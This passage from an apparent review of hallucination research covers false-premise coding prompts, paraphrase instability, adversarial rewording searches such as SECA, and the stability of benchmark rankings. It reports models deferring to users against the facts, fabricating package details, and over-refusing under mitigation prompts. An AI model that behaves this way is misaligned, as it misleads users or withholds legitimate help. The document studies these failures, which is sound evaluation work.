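The models answered 54% of the impossible requests with code that relied on something false or nonexistent. They refused 31% and handled the remaining 15% correctly without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. Error rates for individual models ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. On the solvable requests, the overall error rate was 5%. Since the solvable and impossible requests were worded so similarly, this is good evidence that the false premise caused most of the errors.

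The type of invention mattered a great deal.

| What the request named | Hallucinated, all 17 models | Hallucinated, five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Non-existent crate (Rust) | 87% | 84% |
| Non-existent C header | 76% | 68% |
| Non-existent Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Non-existent PyPI module (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Non-existent Java API | 33% | 15% |

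The rate was only 14% when the request misspelled a real package's name. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, treated all 22 of the invented npm packages and Rust crates as real. Asked to use dotenv-vault-lite, it gave an installation command, several configuration options and a security tip.

These rates are far above those for ordinary coding requests. In Churilov's test, where the prompts contained no invented package names, the models invented at most about 5% of the packages they mentioned. The two tests used different models and denominators, but a gap this large comes mainly from whether the prompt asks for help with a task or asks how to use a package that doesn't exist.

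### Why a plausible invention is harder to catch than a typo

A misspelled package name closely resembles the name of a well-known package. The correct spelling appears many thousands of times in the training text, so a model can easily assign it a high probability and write it in place of the typo. The user then gets working code, which is scored as correct. An invented name doesn't resemble that of any package that would satisfy the request, so to answer correctly the model has to tell the user that the package does not exist. Some of the gap between 94% and 14% therefore reflects how much easier it is to respond correctly to a typo.

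An invented name can also contain enough clues for a model to write convincing code. "Express-fastrouter" combines Express, a real web framework, with a description of what the package would do. No web page lists the packages that don't exist, and an unfamiliar name is weak evidence that a package doesn't, because thousands of real packages have similar names and new ones appear constantly.

Mathematical impossibilities are different, because textbooks state them outright. This probably explains why larger models improved so much more on them.

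| Model size | Mathematical or other theoretical impossibility | Plausible but non-existent package or feature |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion and above | 32% | 61% |

The gpt-oss 20B and 120B models fit the pattern. The 120B model did slightly better than the 20B model on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no better on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

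MiniMax-M3 was the exception, hallucinating on only 31% of the plausible inventions. It reasoned at great length, and on 28 of the 361 requests it reached its output limit without giving an answer. Dasu and colleagues generally counted an empty reply as a hallucination, which added about five percentage points to the model's rate. It also reached the limit on 8 of the 91 solvable requests, so empty replies probably account for most of its 9% hallucination rate there.

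Each kind of request had only 6 to 20 prompts (12 for the invented npm packages), so the exact percentages could change with different prompts. The broad ordering is less likely to change, since ten of the 12 npm prompts fooled at least 16 of the 17 models.

### Invented things and obscure things

Fan and colleagues found that questions about invented items can be easier for models than questions about real but obscure ones. Alongside the main HalluHard benchmark, they wrote 350 short questions about art, research, geography, history and science. The art and research questions used the same templates for invented and real items. The real items were works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. A model might be asked for a painting's dimensions or who wrote a paper.

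Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented titles have no consistent trace in the training data, while obscure ones often have a few. Those traces make a title look familiar and give a guess some chance of being right, but they don't supply the answer.

This is compatible with the result for packages, because the two studies made different comparisons. Fan's team compared invented items with obscure real ones, while Dasu's compared invented items with famous ones whose names were misspelled. A model could fabricate often about invented items, more often about obscure real ones, and rarely about famous ones with misspelled names.

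The tasks also differ. A model can guess how to use a package from its name, but it can't infer a painting's dimensions from the title. "I don't know" is also a natural reply to a short factual question, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on these questions than in HalluHard's long answers. A coding request calls for code, which the model can write fluently whether or not the package is real.

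Reasoning had no consistent effect on abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning.

A benchmark containing only invented items would therefore miss the questions on which these models did worst. It would also give a high score to a model that declined every question about something unfamiliar, even though many unfamiliar things are real.

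### Whether these prompts measure deference

One objection to all these tests is that they measure how readily a model defers to the user rather than how often it hallucinates. Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, call the combination of the two a "fawning hallucination", in which the model prioritizes agreement with the prompt over accuracy.

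Several results support the objection. In *Phare*, models made more errors when the tone changed, even though the claim and the model's knowledge stayed the same, so the extra errors must come from how the model responds to the user. The EchoBench test isolates this effect further by pressing models to abandon correct answers about medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%, according to the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*. The pressure worked best when the user claimed to be a senior physician.

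Similarly, in 19% of the hallucinated replies in the code benchmark, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. Requests that sounded like routine work also led to hallucinations more often than questions did. The rate was 64% for requests beginning "For our internal docs" and 43% for those beginning "I'm learning", followed by the name of a programming language. Dasu and colleagues gave each request only one of these openings, so differences between the requests could explain part of the gap, although the order stayed the same after they adjusted for the type of request.

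Deference to the user's false premise does not explain everything the models made up. When Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 about an invented package called @secure-io/sanitize, it replied that the package came from Microsoft, which the user had not mentioned. About two thirds of the hallucinated replies contained no warning, although the judge agreed with human labels on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. Models that hallucinated more on impossible requests also tended to hallucinate more on solvable ones, with a correlation of 0.64 across the 17 models, and deference cannot cause errors on requests that contain no false premise. However, the correlation may partly reflect general ability, since the older and smaller models did badly on both.

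The hallucination rate on false-premise prompts combines failures to recognise a falsehood with failures to act on that recognition. An evaluator could separate them by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, whether the package or lab test named in the prompt exists. A model that says yes doesn't know the item is invented, while one that says no but still writes about it when a user assumes it exists is deferring to the user. Dasu and colleagues similarly propose that coding tools could ask the model whether a request is feasible before asking for the code.

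The distinction affects which remedy works. Checking a package name against the registry helps with both problems, while permission to contradict the user helps only if the model can already detect that the premise may be false. A developer who runs the installation command faces the same consequences in either case.

### Comparisons with true premises

To measure the effect of a false premise, an evaluator needs similar prompts with true premises. *PHRBENCH* (2026) describes a test with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and coding. Each question came with either truthful context or one of several false contexts, and neither kind gave away the answer. The 18 models answered every prompt ten times. On average, their accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with false context than with truthful context. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%.

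The researchers also recorded how each reply handled the falsehood, whether or not the final answer was right. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Model | Accepted it | Bypassed it | Corrected it | Bypassed or corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 61% | 7% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33% | 28% | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 55% | 4% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 53% |

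In the clinical study, a reply counted as safe if it left out the invented detail. Under that rule, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B would score equally well here. If the judge required an explicit correction, Qwen would pass more than five times as often as GPT-4o-mini. The stricter rule suits a user who holds a false belief and needs to be told so, while the lenient rule may be enough when the false detail is a typing error in a patient's record.

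*AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk fields, found no significant correlation between misinformation in the prompt and the factual quality of long answers, possibly because a long answer contains many claims and the false premise affects only a few of them. The error rate per claim would then barely change.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026) compared false and true premises less closely in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained an invented detail. An error that could alter a patient's treatment appeared in 26.7% of replies to those 45 questions and 1.8% of replies to the others.

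That gap overstates the effect of the false premise, as Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge. Most of the serious errors were fabricated treatment protocols, a label that the coding rules allowed only for questions containing an invention. The two groups of questions were also about different things. A comparison within the 45 questions is more informative. The rate was 24.8% when the invention was a detail in a realistic question and 29.0% when it was the subject of the question, so making the invention more prominent did little to help the models catch it.

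### What a mitigation prompt costs

A warning that the prompt may contain errors could also make a model doubt true details. For example, the model might tell a clinician that a rare but genuine test does not exist. An evaluation in which every case contains an invented detail would not measure such errors, and a model that replied "I cannot verify this" to every case would have a hallucination rate of zero.

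GPT-5's rate may have fallen from 65% to 7.67% because the model could already identify the invented terms and only needed a prompt that allowed it to question them. Alternatively, the prompt may have made it more likely to question any unusual term, real or invented. Matched cases with a real but uncommon detail would distinguish these explanations, but the published abstracts of the two clinical studies report none.

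Whether a warning is worthwhile also depends on how often users make such mistakes. Let q be the share of prompts with a false detail, and let a and b be the rates at which the model accepts false details without and with the warning. Let d be the increase in the share of error-free prompts in which the model wrongly doubts something. The warning prevents more errors than it creates when

$$q\,(a-b) > (1-q)\,d$$

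Suppose 2% of prompts contain a false detail and the warning works as well as it did for GPT-5. It then prevents between 11 and 12 errors per 1,000 prompts. If it causes wrong doubts in more than about 1.2% of the 980 error-free prompts, those doubts outnumber the errors it prevents. If 20% of prompts contain a false detail, that threshold rises to about 14%.

This calculation weights both errors equally. In medicine, a needless doubt may take a minute to check, while an accepted fabrication may affect treatment. If a needless doubt does a tenth as much harm as an accepted fabrication, the limit in the first example rises to about 12%. However, doctors who see a warning in one of every eight replies may start to ignore the warnings, which would reduce the benefit.

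The code benchmark has the controls needed to measure d, but Dasu and colleagues did not test a mitigation prompt. Without any warning, the 17 models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 solvable requests, so they had plenty of room to become more cautious. In Setiawan's test with retrieved documents, a related instruction to abstain if the passages were insufficient also made models decline questions that the passages could answer. A warning about the user's own statements might cause more or fewer wrong refusals than that instruction did, and running the mitigation prompt on matched true and false cases would show which.

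## Rewording a question without changing its meaning

Rewording a question can produce a wrong answer even when the prompt contains no falsehood. People who want the same fact rarely type the same words, and a model computes its token probabilities from the exact words it receives. A new wording seldom changes the result when the right answer is far more probable than the others, but when two answers are nearly tied, swapping a word or reordering a sentence can change which is more probable, and so change the answer even under greedy decoding.

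### Stable scores, changing answers

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 open models from six families on eight benchmarks with fixed answer choices. They asked each question in 10 to 50 equivalent forms. For Wiki-FACTOR, where a model chooses the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used a program to paraphrase the text. For most of the other benchmarks, they kept the wording and changed the worked examples before the question or the order of the answer options.

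Ambiguity here is the share of questions for which a model gives different answers to at least two forms of the question. Self-consistency is the chance, for a single question, that the model gives the same answer to two different forms picked at random. Suppose its answers to five forms are A, A, A, B and C. Only the three pairs of As match, out of ten possible pairs, so self-consistency is 0.3.

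Ganesh and colleagues treat an answer as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. With five forms, one different answer fails a question, because only six of the ten pairs of answers then agree. With 20 forms, a question passes with two different answers but not with three. Even one different answer in 50 counts towards ambiguity, so adding forms can raise ambiguity but not lower it.

The table shows the largest model from each family. The figure after each accuracy is its standard deviation across the forms, in percentage points.

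| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity | Wiki-FACTOR accuracy | Wiki-FACTOR ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 29.0% ± 0.4 | 52.3% | 45.7% ± 1.4 | 42.0% |
| Pythia-12B | 28.2% ± 0.4 | 50.1% | 42.9% ± 1.0 | 38.6% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 28.5% ± 0.6 | 56.4% | 35.1% ± 0.8 | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% | 50.3% ± 1.1 | 47.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% | 48.4% ± 1.2 | 42.3% |
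| OPT-30B | 28.3% ± 0.4 | 50.0% | 43.6% ± 0.9 | 41.4% |

In Med-HALT, a set of medical questions with five options each, only the order of the options changed. Accuracy varied by less than half a point for every model except Bloom, but every model except Llama 3 changed its answer on at least half of the questions. On Wiki-FACTOR, where the wording changed, the models changed their answers on 37–47% of the questions.

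Accuracy hides these changes because answers that go from wrong to right offset those that go from right to wrong, and switches between two wrong options don't affect the score. A model that guessed at random among five options would score about 20% with every ordering, even though nearly all its answers would change at least once over 20 orderings. The models scored only 28% to 35% on Med-HALT, so much of their stability may come from guessing.

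Two models with the same hallucination rate can fail in different ways. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored almost the same on Med-HALT, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions. When a question described a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. The base version of Llama 3 8B, without instruction tuning, switched between options.

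On TruthfulQA, most errors were stable, meaning that they persisted when the question was reworded. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Rewording the question to see whether the answer changes would miss this error, though it would catch an unstable one. Similarly, the scores from four automatic methods for detecting hallucinations separated stable answers from unstable ones far more reliably than right answers from wrong ones.

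With retrieval, wording can also affect the answer by changing which documents the model receives. Ganesh and colleagues paraphrased prompts from Wiki-FACTOR and from FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and ran them through a keyword search. Retrieval increased the share of consistently right answers. But paraphrases of the same prompt often fetched different documents, especially for questions whose answers were unstable, and some errors that had been the same in every wording began to vary with the wording. Keyword search is particularly sensitive to rewording because a synonym can match different pages.

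The researchers did not check that their automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the changed answers on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER may have been reasonable replies to prompts that meant something different.

### Paraphrases that people checked

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked meaning more carefully. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, then discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original question, and then any that failed either of two automatic checks for equivalence. Human annotators read about 1,250 of the remaining paraphrases and judged that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing as the original.

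The researchers tested 13 models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and two sets of mathematics problems, with decoding settings that ruled out random variation. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings, and for up to 47%, different wordings received conflicting verdicts.

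Answers to the factual questions were judged correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these conflicts involve abstentions. GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of SimpleQA's questions right in the original wording and 6.8% right by majority vote, but its verdict changed on 21.8%. At most 15.9% of questions, the sum of the first two figures, could have had a verdict change involving a right answer. On at least 5.9% of questions, then, rewording moved the model between a wrong answer and an abstention, which changes the hallucination rate but not accuracy.

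Models also tend to score higher on the original wording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the wordings than on the original. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that most models scored lower on paraphrased benchmark questions and that few stayed stable. This may be because the models saw the original questions during training, or because the paraphrases are clumsier. The pattern is less clear on TruthfulQA, where several models scored higher after rewording.

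### Average and worst-case rates

An evaluator who asks a question in several wordings has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with five wordings of each question.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it gets wrong | The same 10 in every wording | A different 10 in each wording |
| Average error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong in at least one wording | 10% | 50% |
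| Wrong in every wording | 10% | 0% |

The average rate estimates how often a user who words the question in an ordinary way will get a wrong answer. The worst-case rate is the share of questions for which at least one tested wording produces a wrong answer. It matters more when thousands of people will ask the same question in their own words, or when someone chooses the wording to cause an error.

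The worst-case rate depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. If each one fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 5%, this gives 23% for five wordings, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. A worst-case rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many wordings were tried.

Real failures are not independent, because a model has learned some facts better than others. If the 5% came entirely from one question in 20 that failed in every wording, the worst-case rate would stay at 5% however many wordings the evaluator tried. If no question failed more than once, every question would fail within 20 wordings. An average of 5% over 20 wordings is therefore compatible with any worst-case rate from 5% to 100%.

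Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but tend to produce wrong answers. They then tested each target model on paraphrases of questions it had answered correctly in the original wording, and counted an error only if a language model judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original. SimpleQuestions is a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula.

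| Target model and questions | One paraphrase | At least one of five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% | 35% |
| GPT-5, SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimpleQuestions | 34.8% | 71.1% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3, SimpleQuestions | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQuestions | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92% |

DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed on the same questions across different paraphrases, so trying more paraphrases exposed few new failures. Qwen2.5-3B's failures were close to independent from one paraphrase to the next, perhaps because Yu and colleagues had trained their paraphraser against that model. Llama had a lower error rate than DeepSeek with one paraphrase but a much higher one with five. The comparison is rough because each model received only the questions it had first answered correctly.

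Changing the text around a question also produces clustered failures. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, took questions that three small models had answered correctly six times out of six, then added instructions without altering the question. Between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong, even under harmless instructions. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for responses that were "truthful and meticulously accurate". The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may explain some of the errors.

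Of the questions that failed under at least one of two types of instruction, 29% to 47% failed under both. If the failures were independent, the overlap would be about 2% to 8%. A model can therefore be weak on a question it has answered correctly six times, and it tends to fail the same questions again when the prompt changes.

### Searching for a wording that fails

An evaluator can also use a model's responses to search for a wording that makes it fail. Early searches of this kind often added strings of meaningless tokens to the prompt, which reveal little about the questions people normally ask. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, limited the search to natural rewordings and stated it as an optimisation problem:

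$$\max_{x}\; \log P(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(x, x_0)=1 \;\text{ and }\; x \in \mathcal{N}$$

Here $x_0$ is the original question, $x$ is the rewording and $y^*$ is a chosen wrong answer. The goal is to find the rewording that makes $y^*$ most probable. $E$ equals 1 if the two questions are equivalent, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of questions that read naturally. Equivalence is stricter than similarity, because "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p" look almost the same but have different solutions.

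The search repeats four steps:

1. One language model writes three rewordings of each of the three current candidates.
2. The program keeps those that make the wrong answer more probable than the best wording so far.
3. A stronger language model removes any that add information, leave something out or change the right answer.
4. The program carries the three most effective wordings into the next round.

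The program runs for at most 30 rounds, in which it may try 270 rewordings of one question. It relies on the first language model to write rewordings that read naturally.

Liang and colleagues used 347 multiple-choice questions in 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They kept only questions for which every target model gave the right option the highest probability. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and another language model then classified its explanation as hallucinated. The models answered at temperature 1, so they also counted how often an attack succeeded at least once in 30 tries. The table gives averages over the 16 subjects, calculated from the published results.

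| Target model | Original, one try | Reworded, one try | Original, 30 tries | Reworded, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | under 1% | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | under 1% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | under 1% | 13% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | under 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |

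Repeated sampling accounts for much of the highest hallucination rates. With 30 tries per question, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated at least once on 56% of the questions in their original wording, so the fair comparison for its 83% is 56%, not 7%. For the two GPT models, the rewording mattered more than the number of tries.

The successful rewordings were generally longer than the originals and used a more varied vocabulary. The prompts required the model to name an option before explaining it, so it could not work out the answer first. Liang and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, so these rates may not apply to them.

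### Searching when the model has the right text

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, tested how rewording a question affects answers based on retrieved text. They kept the text fixed, so any difference in the answers came from the model and not from the search engine. They tested five open and five closed models with greedy decoding, and used a language model to judge whether each answer was faithful to the text.

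The table shows the share of faithful answers from the closed models before and after a search based on SECA. FailSafeQA contains long financial documents, while ANAH-v2 has shorter texts on a range of topics. The texts in FaithEval deliberately contradict common knowledge.

| Model | FaithEval | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72% → 22% | 94% → 72% | 100% → 76% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84% → 42% | 98% → 72% | 100% → 78% |
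| GPT-5-chat | 92% → 38% | 96% → 82% | 100% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% → 48% | 100% → 84% | 100% → 86% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82% → 36% | 98% → 46% | 100% → 60% |

The largest drops came on FaithEval, where an unfaithful answer may be true. GPT-5-mini fell from 72% to 22%, but its additional unfaithful answers were not necessarily false.

Many of the failures were not hallucinations in the usual sense. In about 23% of the successful attacks on closed models, the model refused, hedged or said that the text did not contain enough information. On open models, the share was 56% for a version of the search that explicitly aimed for the reply "Unable to answer". Other answers were incomplete. GPT-5-nano listed five subsidiaries of a bank's parent company for the original question, but only three after the rewording.

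These are also worst-case results, because the SECA-based search ran for up to 30 rounds per question and a second method could make up to 50 attempts. A user who happened to phrase the question differently would usually get much better results than those in the table.

### Whether the question stayed the same

If a rewording changes the question's meaning, a different answer may be correct. The human checks suggest this is a small problem for ordinary paraphrases and a larger one for rewordings found by deliberate search. The last column gives the share of rewordings that passed the automatic checks but that people judged not to be equivalent. Two figures joined by "and" come from separate annotators.

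| Study | How it chose rewordings | Rejected by people |
|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Ordinary paraphrase | 2% to 8% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Search for failures | 11% and 19% |
| Liang and colleagues | Search for failures | 23% and 32% |

Searching for a rewording that changes a model's answer raises the risk of changing the question's meaning, because that is an easy way to change the answer. In one test on Gemma 3 1B, Sharma and colleagues loosened the limit on how much a rewording could differ from the original during the search. Every attack then seemed to succeed, but the final equivalence check rejected 93% of them.

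Some of the published examples look doubtful even though they passed. One changes a question about the number of shares into one about a number per share. Another turns a question about the best description of a disease that kills Tasmanian devils into one about how to classify the organism that spreads it. MiniMax M2.1 replied that it was a transmissible cancer, which is true but contradicts the false text supplied with the question.

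Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero for their rewordings, but the language model that measured this error had also filtered the rewordings during the search, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. Their human check is more informative, though its sample was probably small. The published figures are consistent with 52 pairs, of which the automatic checker passed 31.

Even if people had rejected a third of the successful rewordings, GPT-4o mini's error rate on a single try would have risen from under 1% to about 12%. The true share of invalid rewordings could be higher among the successes, since the search selected them. People also disagree about what counts as equivalent. The two annotators who checked 150 examples for Sharma and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with each other about as well as with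 the automatic judge, so a stricter or more lenient reading of "the same question" would change the worst-case rate even if every model reply stayed the same.

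## Whether the ranking of models survives a change of setup

A change of setup can raise or lower every model's hallucination rate and still leave the models in the same order. The order changes only if the new setup affects some models more than others. Suppose model A's rate is g percentage points lower than model B's. If a new setup changes A's rate by $\Delta_A$ and B's by $\Delta_B$, B overtakes A when

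$$\Delta_A-\Delta_B > g$$

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. In this example, four models take the same test under three setups.

| Model | Hallucination rate, setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| D | 40% | 60% | 41% |

Four models form six pairs. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the number of pairs. Setup 2 adds 20 points to every rate and reverses no pair, so its correlation with setup 1 is 6/6, or 1. Setup 3 reverses two pairs, putting B ahead of A and D ahead of C, so its correlation with setup 1 is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Unrelated orders give 0 on average, and a complete reversal gives −1. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference between each model's ranks in the two setups and gives 0.6 for setup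 3, so Kendall and Spearman figures are not directly comparable.

Neither measure gives extra weight to first place. Kendall's correlation would be 0.67 if only A and B had swapped places, or if only C and D had, although only the first swap changes the winner.

### Two reversals

In HalluHard, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower average hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without web search (53.8% against 60.0%) but a higher one with search (38.2% against 30.2%). The ranking reversed because search lowered Opus's rate by 14 points more than GPT's.

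Turning on search reversed the order of GPT and Opus in all four fields. In law, research and medicine, GPT led without search and Opus led with it, although Opus's 2.6-point lead in law could be chance. In programming, Opus led without search and GPT led with it.

This comparison covers only two models, and each used its own developer's search tool. Both ran at their default reasoning effort, medium for GPT and high for Claude. Fan and colleagues also tested other effort levels in law, without search. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 28.8% at low effort, while Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level tested. GPT's lead in law therefore depended on having reasoning turned on.

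In the clinical tests with invented details, GPT-4o had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 by default (53% against 65%) but a higher one with a mitigation prompt (23% against 7.67%). The prompt lowered GPT-5's rate by 57 points and GPT-4o's by 30.

Those figures come from two separate studies. *Multi model assurance analysis* tested GPT-4o and collected 300 replies per model in each condition. Omar and colleagues probably collected as many for GPT-5, since 7.67% is 23 out of 300. Gaps of 12 and 15 points are unlikely to be due to chance in samples of that size. A bigger concern is that the two models may not have received the same mitigation prompt.

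### Twelve models under 26 setups

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested rankings more systematically. A harness is the software and settings that turn a model's output into a score. Parupudi tested twelve open-weight models under 26 setups, using the same 3,679 four-option multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Parupudi used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling could not affect the results.

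Twenty-four of the setups combine four prompt formats with six orders of the answer options. In these, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for a letter or digit. The other two use likelihood scoring. The program computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, averages this over the option's tokens, and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Evaluators use all of these methods in practice, and Parupudi designed none of them to make a model fail.

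Gemma4-31b got between 31% and 89% of the questions right, depending on the setup. Even the steadiest model, mixtral-8x7b, ranged from 48% to 66%.

Parupudi compared the ranking from a reference setup, which used plain letter labels, the original option order and written answers, with the rankings from the other 25 setups. The Kendall correlation averaged 0.42, so on average about 29% of the 66 pairs of models switched order. The lowest correlation was −0.09, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

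Four models came first in at least one setup.

| Format or scoring method | Setups | First place | Winner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 87% to 89% |
| Letters in brackets | 6 | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 81% to 82% |
| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 60% to 63% |
| Letters, with an instruction to read carefully | 6 | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74% to 75% |
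| Likelihood | 2 | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 61% |

The two wins under likelihood scoring were by one and three questions, so either model could have come first in both. But mixtral-8x7b was only 11th of 12 in the reference setup, and gemma4-31b, the reference winner, fell to ninth and tenth under likelihood scoring. The wins with digit labels were clear, by 91 to 292 questions, so an evaluator could change the winner just by labelling the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D.

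### Stable and unstable questions

To find out which questions produce the ranking, Parupudi sorted them into stable and unstable ones for each model. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 setups or wrong in all 26, and unstable otherwise. Parupudi then compared each pair of neighbouring models in the reference ranking on the questions that were stable for both.

On the stable questions, neighbouring models scored almost the same. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on a single question, and the remaining two differed on some questions but got the same number right. Gemma4-31b, for example, got 176 more questions right than llama3.3-70b in the reference setup, but only one more on the stable questions. Across the ten pairs with any gap in the reference setup, unstable questions accounted for an average of 95.7% of it.

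Parupudi concludes that "the order is not in the data". The split into stable and unstable questions does not establish this, because a single different result in 26 setups makes a question unstable. If one model gets a question right in all 26 setups and another in only 20, the first is better at that question, but the question still counts as unstable. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both models in a pair, so the stable group had few questions on which a difference could appear.

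The number of setups in which two neighbours change places is more direct evidence. The table shows seven of the 11 pairs.

| Higher in the reference setup | Lower | Gap in accuracy | Setups that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | llama3.3-70b | 4.8 points | 8 of 26 |
| gemma4-12b | qwen3-14b | 0.1 points | 21 of 26 |
| qwen3-32b | qwen3-4b | 5.2 points | 1 of 26 |
| qwen3-4b | gemma4-e4b | 4.8 points | 12 of 26 |
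| gemma4-e4b | llama3.1-8b | 5.8 points | 8 of 26 |
| llama3.1-8b | mixtral-8x7b | 1.3 points | 19 of 26 |
| mixtral-8x7b | llama3.2-3b | 8.2 points | 0 of 26 |

Mixtral-8x7b beat llama3.2-3b in all 26 setups tested, even though unstable questions accounted for the entire gap between them.

The order of other pairs is much less stable. Three of the four pairs with gaps of 4.8 to 5.8 points reversed in 8 to 12 setups, even though a gap of about 5 points on 3,679 questions is far too large to come from the choice of questions and would pass an ordinary significance test. The exception was the pair of Qwen models, perhaps because models from one family respond to a change of format in similar ways.

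Shortening a test made the winner depend more on the setup. When Parupudi cut the test to 100 random questions, an average of 5.1 models came first in at least one setup, compared with four on the full test. Choosing the 100 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones raised the average to 5.7. Those questions were also more often unstable than the rest.

### What remains without likelihood scoring

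Parupudi measured how much each part of the setup matters by counting the questions that a model still gets right when only that part varies. Average accuracy in the reference setup was 75%. Models still got 60% of the questions right under every change of option order, 40% under every change of prompt format, and 31% under the change to likelihood scoring. Likelihood scoring therefore caused the largest drop, although it accounts for just two of the 26 setups.

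An evaluator who thinks likelihood scoring is unsuitable for chat models can leave those two out. The number of models that rank first in at least one setup then falls from four to two. gemma4-31b ranks first in 16 of the remaining 24 setups and qwen3-14b in the other eight.

It stabilises the rest of the ranking much less. The correlation averages 0.42 across 25 comparisons, none of which is below −0.09. Even if both likelihood setups were at −0.09, the other 23 would average at most about 0.47, and more than a quarter of the pairs of models would still reverse in a typical setup.

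Individual scores also keep most of their range when the likelihood setups are excluded. In one setup with digits, gemma4-31b scored no more than 52%, the score of second-placed llama3.3-70b. Gemma4-31b's accuracy therefore still varies by at least 36 points, compared with 58 points when the likelihood setups are included. It beat llama3.3-70b in all 18 setups with letters, but lost to it in all six with digits and in the two likelihood setups.

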